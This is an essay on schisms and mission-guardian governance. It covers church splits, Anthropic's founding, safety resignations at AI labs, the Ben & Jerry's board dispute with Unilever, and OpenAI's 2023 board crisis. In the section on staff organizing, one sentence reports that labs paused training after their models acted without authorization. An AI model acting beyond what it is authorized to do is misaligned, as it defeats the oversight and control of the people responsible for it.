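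Size has a clearer effect on the risk of a split. Doubling a denomination's membership raises its yearly risk by about 35 percent. Larger denominations may have more diverse members, or their leaders may find it harder to control distant congregations. Sutton and Chaves could not tell which explanation is right, though denominations with a distinctive ethnic identity, which should be more uniform, were not reliably less likely to split.

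Belonging to the liberal federation lowered the risk of schism by about 70 percent. Sutton and Chaves attribute this to tolerance of dissent, because membership in conservative federations made no measurable difference. But the estimate for conservative federations is very imprecise, with a 95 percent interval that runs from a 70 percent reduction in risk to a tripling, so membership in any federation might have helped. An earlier study by Liebman, Sutton and Wuthnow (1988), which covered 1890 to 1980, also found more schisms in larger denominations and fewer in the liberal federation. But it counted any denomination that had ever joined as a member throughout its history, and it used much of the same data, so it adds little independent support.

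Central control had no clear effect on schism. Denominations run by bishops, the most centralized kind in the sample, split about as often as those that left authority to each congregation. Having a seminary, which gives a denomination influence over ministers' careers, made no difference either. These were the tests of whether making it hard to leave prevents schism. Neither showed that it does, but they can't rule it out, because the estimate for bishops is compatible with anything from a 70 percent lower risk to a 55 percent higher one. Sutton and Chaves expect that including Catholics and Episcopalians would have shown that central control reduces schism.

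### Pressure from outside

In the same study, outside conditions such as wars, immigration, business failures and recent schisms in other denominations did not predict when a church would split.

Research on social movements, including Balser (1997), gives more weight to outside conditions. After a conservative party won the Czech elections in 1992, the environmental group Rainbow Movement faced government harassment, falling public support and a loss of funding for its campaigns. These pressures deepened ideological divisions within the group, and it eventually split. Churches may be less exposed to such pressures because most of their money comes from their members, whereas a campaigning group can lose a large grant or its access to government ministers in a single year.

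An AI company resembles the campaigning group more than the church, since it depends on outsiders for money and computing power. If its board halted a profitable model, the company could lose both, and the shortage would worsen any existing disagreement about whether the halt was right.

Case studies like this one can show how a split came about but not how often splits happen. The same is true of accounts of quarrels within American advocacy groups since 2020, because journalists have little reason to cover groups that aren't fighting.

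### How companies divide

Companies with ordinary owners split too. In 1957 eight scientists and engineers who were unhappy with the management of Shockley Semiconductor left and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. In 1968 two of the eight, Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, left Fairchild and founded Intel. Both groups of founders could take their skills with them and find investors to fund a new company, so leaving was easy despite the financial incentives to stay.

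Owners can usually settle disputes without dividing the organization, which is an advantage of ownership. A shareholder who dislikes a company's direction can sell, and the company loses nothing, whereas a congregation that leaves its denomination takes its members and their donations with it. A founder can buy out a partner, and shareholders can vote, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did in 2025. These methods do not bind the staff, however.

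The available figures don't show that companies split less than churches, because they don't measure the same thing. A fair comparison would count the years in which a group left a company together and founded a rival, across companies chosen without regard to whether they had ever split. Executive turnover is not a substitute, since most executives leave alone. Neither are figures on how often founders part, because a founder who sells out to a partner does not create a second company. The churches' 0.7 percent shows that organizations held together by belief can last a long time, but without a matching rate for companies, it is unclear whether they last longer than firms.

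Selection also affects the comparison. If Hansmann is right that owners with conflicting interests govern themselves badly, companies whose owners would have fought may never have formed or may have closed early. Churches are not selected in the same way, since a denomination can survive for a century even when its members disagree.

### Anthropic's split from OpenAI

Staff at the leading AI companies often say they joined for a mission, and many also hold valuable shares. Some have left anyway, which suggests that money is not enough to hold such organizations together.

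Seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left and founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company had a safety team before it had a product. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees say the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also say that personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman played a part.

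Anthropic's break from OpenAI was a full split, and it fits the pattern in the churches fairly well. OpenAI was only about five years old and had recently reorganized, adding a for-profit arm in 2019. Like the churches that broke away and still called themselves Methodist or Lutheran, Anthropic kept the cause and claimed to serve it better.

One split is not enough to establish a rate. If Anthropic's founding is the only split counted in OpenAI's first eleven years, the rate is about 9 percent a year, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.2 to 51 percent, which includes the churches' rate. Choosing OpenAI as an example because it split also leads to overestimating how often such companies split.

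The split also made Anthropic's founders rich. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, though its value has since fallen closer to $1 trillion. Nobody could have counted on that in 2021. Still, a faction that leaves an AI company can raise money from investors who hope to own part of the next one, which makes splits easier than in a church or charity.

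Anthropic has since faced the same complaint. On the day it listed, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company wanted AI developers to compete on safety and remained true to its vision.

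### OpenAI's safety departures

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), resigned in May 2024, days after Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and co-leader of his team. Fortune (2024) quoted Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and reported that he had disagreed with the leadership for some time about the company's priorities. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly reaffirmed their commitment to safety and wrote that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Leike went to Anthropic, and Sutskever cofounded Safe Superintelligence.

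Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser, followed in October. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, described his exit as one of a series of such departures. Adler also left, and Fortune (2025) reported his warning that AI companies were taking a very risky gamble with humanity. On Monday of that week, Altman had welcomed competition from the Chinese company DeepSeek and promised to bring forward some OpenAI releases.

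These people came largely from one part of the company and gave similar reasons for leaving, but they did not leave together or all go to the same place, so their departures were not a split like Anthropic's. A board that only counted resignations would have seen a small loss, even though the people who left were the ones most likely to tell it that a model was unsafe.

Later disputes concerned other parts of the mission. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics, resigned in March 2026 over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. According to Michigan Public (2026), she thought surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorization deserved more deliberation than they had received, but she expressed "deep respect" for Altman and the team. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

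David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026), announced his departure in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026. He wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", but that this approach was no longer good enough as its systems became more capable. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

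Robinson also wrote that three and a half years made him one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). That could mean that many people had left, but it could also mean that the company had hired so quickly that most of its staff were newer than he was.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

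Jacob Coxon resigned in early September 2026 after three years of training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were locked in a race because they believed no rival would be as careful. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake.

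Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up all his Anthropic shares when he left, because he had been there four months and the shares vest only after six. Coxon presented this as a reason to believe him, since he no longer gained from a higher valuation. He still owned OpenAI shares, but he criticized that company too. Mills adds that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, so their shares had presumably vested.

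If that is right, shares may delay departures without preventing them. People with doubts wait for the next grant and then leave, or keep waiting for another. Outsiders can't tell how many stayed for that reason, and Coxon's stake had built up for only four months, so his willingness to forfeit it is weak evidence of how a typical colleague would behave.

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared that pressure to race would make it do so. Two colleagues confirmed much of what he had said about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and was speaking for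 himself, said that senior employees were more worried than junior ones (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Marks attributed the companies' persistence to commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks agree on most of the facts. They disagree about whether a worried person does more good inside the company or outside it, and sales figures cannot settle that question. Money may influence the answer, but so may a sincere belief that a careful company should stay at the front. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon's resignation became public, described former colleagues who felt trapped between these arguments. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that competition makes every leading company underinvest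 in safety. He was joining METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, to work on outside checks.

### Should the worried people leave?

In an essay of October 8, 2026, *Bengio*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio told researchers at the leading AI companies to leave. He argued that safety work there was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He conceded that people inside have far more information and resources than the public does. He also had jobs to offer at his nonprofit, LawZero, which has no shareholders and had just received commitments of more than $200 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. An employer like that makes leaving easier for anyone who cares more about the mission than the shares.

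If enough people took Bengio's advice, boards with the power to order a halt would find it harder to use. Directors need employees who will report a danger, judge whether it is serious and carry out an order to stop. Each time a safety researcher leaves, the remaining staff are, on average, more comfortable with going ahead. Once the most worried employees had left, the rest would be more likely to respond to a halt by threatening to quit en masse, as OpenAI's staff did when the board dismissed Altman in 2023.

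The case for leaving is that those who stay may change nothing while lending the company their good name. Lawmakers and the public also learn things from public resignations that a company would not volunteer. Coxon's announcement drew more than 115 million views. However, departures increase outside pressure but weaken internal support for a board that wants to stop.

Staff can also organize without resigning. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorization, and Nolan's September article attributes the pauses partly to this growing concern. The pauses were limited, and on August 28 OpenAI began training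 a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

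## Ben and Jerry's: mission directors whom the owner could not remove

From 2000 to 2025, the consumer goods group Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker, but could not remove the directors who protected the company's social purpose. When they disagreed about the mission, the two sides had to stay together, whereas unhappy staff at an AI company can leave and found another.

### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

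Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and kept control when it sold shares to the public in 1984. They supported progressive causes and paid livable wages. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50 percent from its peak, and several rivals wanted to buy the company. In a court brief, Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the independent directors say Unilever told its lawyer to design a governance structure that would set its bid apart.

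Unilever became the only shareholder but agreed to fill only two of the board's 11 seats. The other nine were for independent directors, who elected one another by majority vote. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors requested it in writing. The table shows how the merger terms divided the main powers, according to Fried and Reiter.

| Power | Who held it |
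|---|---|
| Appointing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors |
| Finance, operations and anything not given to the board | Unilever, through the chief executive |
| Preserving the "historical social mission" | The board had "primary responsibility" |
| Licensing and other uses of the brand | The chief executive, but the board could block a use it reasonably judged harmful to the brand's integrity |
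| Charitable giving | The board |

Because Unilever owned every share, no independent director could have a financial stake in Ben & Jerry's itself. The arrangement also had no end date, which Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, said distinguished the deal. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," he said.

Licensing was an obvious source of conflict between the two sides. A license lets another company make and sell ice cream under the Ben & Jerry's name, so renewing one is both an operating decision and a decision about the brand. The board could use its veto only if its judgment was reasonable, and Unilever could always dispute that it was.

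### Two decades of private disputes

In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors say they objected because the closure would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the plant open. They say they also resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, received more than $68 million from Unilever over 24 years.

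Relations were often tense, and the directors sometimes considered suing, but they did not sue until 2022. Most of this history comes from the directors' own court filings. If it is accurate, directors with no financial stake and no shareholder votes won arguments about operations for two decades. Those wins concerned one plant and a few ingredients, which cost little for a company of Unilever's size.

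### The decision of July 2021

Avi Zinger had held the license for Israel since the late 1980s. He also sold the ice cream in territories that Israel has controlled since 1967, including the West Bank. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to end those sales. Anuradha Mittal, who ran the nonprofit Oakland Institute, became the board's chair in 2018. In 2020 the board told management to plan a withdrawal.

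On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022, but that its ice cream would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive added the promise to stay in Israel against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC News that the statement did not reflect its position. That promise was hard to keep because Israeli law forbids a company to sell in one place and refuse to sell in another. Fried and Reiter conclude that the board could end sales in the territories only by ending them in Israel too.

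Fried and Reiter write that the directors acted over Unilever's objections, while the directors say Unilever supported them at first. The two sides also disagree about whether the decision was part of the mission. Fried and Reiter point out that the mission had included sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to a growth hormone for dairy cows, and that the charter called the mission "nonpartisan". The directors reply that the company had campaigned on Cold War spending and the Gulf War before Unilever bought it. The merger agreement allowed the mission's objectives to evolve if they stayed consistent with its history, and a board could honestly read that as permitting the decision or not.

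### Unilever overrides the board

More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever's shares. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the total at almost $1 billion. Zinger sued both Unilever and Ben and Jerry's, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation. Shareholders also sued Unilever for not telling them about the decision sooner, but a judge dismissed their case (The Forward, *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott*).

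In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the business in Israel and the territories permanently, so he no longer needed the license that the board had wanted to end. He received the Hebrew version of the brand and the right to register an Arabic one, but not the English trademarks.

The directors sued the next month and settled in December. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. In a later amendment it agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almond farmers. But Unilever rejected the groups Mittal chose, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found its first refusal reasonable.

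The directors sued again in November 2024. They accused Unilever of blocking four calls for a ceasefire in Gaza and of threatening to dismantle the board and sue its members, as Fortune (2024) reported. They later added that Unilever had blocked a post because it named Donald Trump. They also say that Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice cream business, told Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, to fix the board, adding, "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change."

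Stever left in 2025. Unilever says he resigned voluntarily and denies censoring Ben & Jerry's, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Unilever stopped funding the foundation in June 2025, accusing its trustees of resisting basic oversight. The directors reply that Unilever had never audited the foundation before they sued, and that the audit found no wrongdoing.

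### Magnum's nine-year limit

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a 19.9 percent stake. Magnum had told investors that the separation would not change Ben & Jerry's governance. Within days of the spinoff, it amended the bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years they had already served. That disqualified Mittal, who had joined the board in 2008, and two other directors. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the other three independent directors resigned rather than sign. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that only the owner's two representatives remained.

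VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum* quotes Magnum describing the changes as "wholly aligned with the merger agreement." The directors argue that disqualifying a sitting director amounts to removal, which the agreement forbids without a majority's written request. They also say the code would have given Magnum control over their personal phones.

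On August 21, 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes his finding that the board's listed powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's". Castel allowed the former directors to challenge the new eligibility rules, but he has not decided whether those rules were lawful.

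Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen complained that the company had appointed them improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The new directors have experience in civil rights, social justice and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). They may share their predecessors' values, but directors who owe their seats to the owner have more reason to avoid conflict with it.

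Magnum then accused Mittal of abusive behavior, of appointing friends to the board, and of channeling about $350,000 from the foundation to the Oakland Institute. Her lawyer calls the accusations a campaign of intimidation over her advocacy for Palestinian rights, and says Unilever executives had denounced such allegations as slander (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026)). Mittal has sued for defamation, and no court has ruled on the allegations. In principle, a director without shares can still have a private interest in where an organization's money goes, and owning shares would not remove that interest.

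### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter call mission guardians "agents without principals". They think a company installs guardians because it believes that it should serve society as well as investors, that investor-appointed directors won't do so, and that self-appointed directors will. They accept the standard worry that guardians will do too little, but argue that guardians may also do too much, since nobody can reward them for serving an open-ended mission well or replace them for serving it badly.

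Fried and Reiter argue that the directors of Ben & Jerry's damaged Unilever, a far larger company than the one they oversaw, and left Zinger with a permanent right to make the sales the directors had tried to end. They call the chance of such "double trouble" elsewhere "Ben & Jerry's risk", and they consider OpenAI in 2023 a second case.

The claim that the directors defeated their own mission is partly right, because sales in the territories became more secure. But Unilever made the transfer, and the directors say it had no right to do so without their consent. The directors also won promises worth about $25 million for causes they cared about, although some of that money is still in dispute. In a footnote, Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misjudged their power or cared more about taking a stand than succeeding. If they mainly wanted to take a stand, they achieved something,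 but other people bore heavy losses as a result.

The financial harm is harder to measure than Fried and Reiter's summary suggests. They report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in value soon after the announcement, and Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever published disappointing results the same week and warned that rising commodity costs would reduce its profit margins. The pension funds' sales totaled about $1 billion, less than 1 percent of Unilever's value of about $150 billion at the time.

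Fried and Reiter also mention the resignation of Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope. They cite a Reuters headline that linked his exit to a failed bid for a GSK business and to the arrival of the activist investor Nelson Peltz. The boycott may have contributed, since Peltz had urged Jope to end it. Isolating the boycott's effect would require comparing Unilever's shares with those of rivals facing the same costs, which Fried and Reiter do not do.

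Two breakdowns also cannot show how often guardians do too much, and the quiet decades at Ben & Jerry's need explaining. Unilever could not remove the directors in 2008 or in 2021, so their security alone cannot explain why the fight began when it did. Fried told Gioino that an arrangement must work for the long term, including under successors "who are not as congenial". That is a good reason to plan for a bad board, but it is not evidence of how likely one is.

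Fried discloses that he worked as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of these disputes. He does not say which dispute it concerned or which side he worked for. Readers can check the merger terms and dates against public documents, so his involvement matters most for judgments such as Fried and Reiter's agreement with Unilever that the boycott fell outside the mission.

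Van den Hoek (2025) reached a more favorable verdict in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*. She found that independent directors' control of the board had been "surprisingly resilient" in protecting the mission, and far more effective than contractual promises. She wrote this before Magnum changed the bylaws, which weakens her conclusion. But she also argued that the founders' decision to sell in 2000 had decided the company's fate, and the events of December 2025 support that.

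### Missing stakes or divided authority?

If each independent director had held $500,000 of Unilever shares, a 6 percent fall, roughly the drop that week, would have cost each of them $30,000. That might have made a hesitant director more cautious, but probably not one who thought the sales were morally wrong. In the peace-deal surveys, offers of money made absolutists on this same conflict angrier. Cohen and Greenfield also supported political causes for years while they were the largest shareholders in Ben and Jerry's, though they at least paid part of the cost themselves.

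The division of authority explains more of what happened after the decision. The board could announce a withdrawal, but the chief executive who had to carry it out answered to Unilever, so the company contradicted its own board on the first day. Unilever could sell the Israeli business but could not replace the directors who objected. Under Castel's ruling, the directors could not sue in the company's name to enforce their powers under the agreement. Each side could obstruct the other but could not settle the dispute. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, whose directors also lack a financial stake, avoided this because it had enough votes to replace the company's board.

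Authority was also divided during the quiet years, so it explains the timing no better than the board's lack of a stake does. The difference was the size of the dispute. Earlier disagreements cost Unilever little and left room for compromise, but this one provoked state governments and left less room, because the company could only renew a license or not. The board's lack of a stake may have made it more willing to start such a fight, and the divided authority then kept the fight going for years.

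If Unilever had been able to remove the directors, it probably would have ended the dispute in 2021, but in its own favor and regardless of what the mission required. When Magnum did force them out, the fight continued in court. The departures also don't fit the usual picture of mission-only boards as reckless. The independent directors did not dismiss a chief executive during the dispute. They say Unilever forced out Stever. Magnum, the owner with money at stake, drove out all six of them.

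## OpenAI in November 2023

Unilever and Magnum took more than four years to get rid of directors whom the merger agreement protected. OpenAI's investors also had no power to remove its directors, yet three of the four who dismissed Sam Altman resigned within days. People who distrust mission-only boards cite this case more than any other, and sworn testimony from 2025 and 2026 now lets us check their claims.

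### Control and profit under the 2019 structure

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity. By 2017 they had decided they needed an enormous computer and began to discuss for-profit structures that could pay for one. The cofounder Ilya Sutskever later testified that "if there is no funding, there is no big computer," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

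In March 2019, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under its nonprofit, and any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit. According to OpenAI (2019), every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter, a published set of principles, came before their own financial stake.

OpenAI's announcement also confirms that a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company, as Fried and Reiter write. Mathews's report that none could was wrong. The exception mattered because only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

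Microsoft invested a total of $13 billion in OpenAI in 2019, 2021 and 2023, including $10 billion in 2023. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), Microsoft received an exclusive license to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, fees for cloud computing, a share of profits, and a right to take part in "major decisions" that affected sales of the technology. Its 49 percent interest in the company gave it no vote on the nonprofit's board.

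On paper the nonprofit was an owner by Hansmann's definition, since it had control and was the residual claimant. In practice its claim on the profits was remote. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Elon Musk, an OpenAI cofounder who was suing the company. By Schizer's figures, reported by Luciano-Adams (2026) in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, OpenAI had to pay out $275 billion under the 2023 terms before the nonprofit could collect the remainder. Of that $275 billion, $92 billion would go to Microsoft, about seven times its investment, and $6.08 billion, or 2.2 percent, to the nonprofit. The investors' portions would also grow by 20 percent a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid them.

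### Six directors and four votes

The board had eight members in 2019 and six by November 2023.

| Director | Position | Vote on dismissing Altman | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Took no part | Returned as chief executive; rejoined the board in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President and chair of the board | Took no part | Returned as president, not as a director |
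| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | For | Left the board; left OpenAI in May 2024 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | For | Stayed on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | For | Resigned |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | For | Resigned |

By November 2023, three outside directors from 2019, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Holden Karnofsky, had left, and Toner had joined. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, sworn testimony given in October 2025 before the trial, Sutskever says he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but it was not feasible while most directors were "obviously friendly" with Altman. The departures changed that, so the timing of the dismissal depended partly on vacancies that the self-perpetuating board had not filled.

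D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could not form a majority of the six directors without Sutskever. The three were independent directors and held no shares, according to OpenAI's (2023) announcement of Altman's dismissal. Sutskever did hold shares. He testified that his stake was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and $7 billion in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Fried and Reiter's impression that the directors owned little or nothing is therefore wrong about him. Toner testified that the decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns about Altman, Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (2026).

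### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday, November 17, the board announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid" with it. The announcement gave no examples. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, and said that Brockman would no longer chair the board but would keep his job. Brockman and three others, including the director of research, quit the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had no warning and thought a director should have called him first.

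By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were preparing a new subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that hiring them could have cost nearly $25 billion, which is almost twice what Microsoft had put into OpenAI. He said he wanted to stop them from starting their own company or joining a competitor. McCauley testified that the directors, meanwhile, heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them about an "evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

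Altman, Brockman, the four directors and Microsoft negotiated through the weekend. Fortune (2023) reported that the talks failed at about 3 a.m. on Monday, New York time. The board then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, and Microsoft announced its job offer.

Employees began signing a letter that day, threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. PYMNTS counted more than 500 signatures, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees (97 percent) had signed by the end of the day. Sutskever also signed, and wrote publicly that he regretted taking part in the board's actions. That left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as the only directors holding out.

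The board gave way late on Tuesday, and Altman's return was OpenAI's third change of chief executive in five days. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined D'Angelo on a new board. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some proposed directors and approved others, though Taylor testified that the outgoing board had technically made the appointments. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried about the new directors' lack of safety experience. The attempt to replace Altman thus left him in place with fewer directors likely to challenge him, which is why Fried and Reiter treat it as a case of guardians doing too much.

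### How the pressures worked together

OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares to a group of investors led by Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm. The group planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, or possibly more, from employees and other holders at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If employees had sold all of the $1 billion in equal amounts, each would have received about $1.3 million, though the real amounts must have varied a great deal. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the dismissal put the sale in doubt weeks before it was due to close. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale was back on track as soon as Altman returned.

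Employees who threaten to quit usually risk their income, but Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk. Toner testified that the offer "significantly increased the credibility" of the threat and "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission. The directors had to compare an OpenAI under Altman with an OpenAI that had almost no staff, whose former employees would be doing the same work at Microsoft without a nonprofit board overseeing them.

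Microsoft could also have withstood OpenAI's collapse. When a lawyer asked Nadella about having said in an interview that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them", he explained that Microsoft would keep its rights to the technology. OpenAI would have had much more trouble replacing Microsoft's data centers. Wang (2026) reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that Nadella denies demanding Altman's reinstatement and says he was trying to stabilize the company. A lawyer for Musk said that Nadella was instrumental in the reinstatement. The job offer would have had much the same effect whatever his motive.

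Other investors openly pressed for Altman's return, although they could not vote on it and their contracts stated that the mission came first. Those contracts defined what investors could demand from the company, but did not oblige anyone to keep working there or to invest more.

### Was the company's destruction consistent with the mission?

After the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would not survive without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied, in even more direct terms, that it would be consistent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the employees cited the remark as a grievance in their letter. When a lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had agreed with Toner, he said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would, but that his answer at the time was "definitely"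 no.

Toner had a reasonable case in principle. OpenAI's mission is that AGI should benefit humanity, and the organization's survival is only a means to that. When OpenAI announced the capped-profit company, it said it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, even if investors received nothing, to avoid a race that would squeeze out safety work.

Such a proposal arrived the same weekend. Sutskever testified that Anthropic discussed merging with OpenAI and taking over its leadership, though he did not know which side had approached the other first. He was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

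Mission-only incentives are supposed to give directors, among other things, some willingness to lose the company, because a director who could never accept that loss could not order a halt that might bankrupt it. But the executives who heard the remark were deciding whether to resign, and they and their staff had jobs and shares to lose. To them, it meant that people with nothing at risk would let them lose both. The remark also did not explain why Altman's conduct was serious enough to justify that loss.

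### Candor, trust and safety

The board said it removed Altman because he had not been consistently candid with it. In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that trust between the old board and Altman had broken down, and that the directors had described their reasons accurately. It also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances, or what OpenAI had told investors. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

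WilmerHale's finding about safety is about why the directors acted, not whether OpenAI's models were safe. The firm reported to a committee whose members had joined the board through the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI released only a summary. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, and Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Journal.

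The former directors described their concerns more fully at the trial. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. For example, the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. McCauley said that directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. She had thought the structure could withstand investor pressure, but only if executives kept the board informed.

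This testimony is compatible with WilmerHale's finding, but it makes the distinction between trust and safety seem less clear. Outside directors cannot test a model themselves and rely on what executives tell them. If they don't believe the chief executive, that is a safety problem even if nobody disagrees about any particular model.

Sutskever's 52-page memo to the independent directors accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing AGI safely. Its weakness is that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever admitted that he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved because "it didn't occur to me". One section concerned a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, but he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned how important firsthand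 knowledge was.

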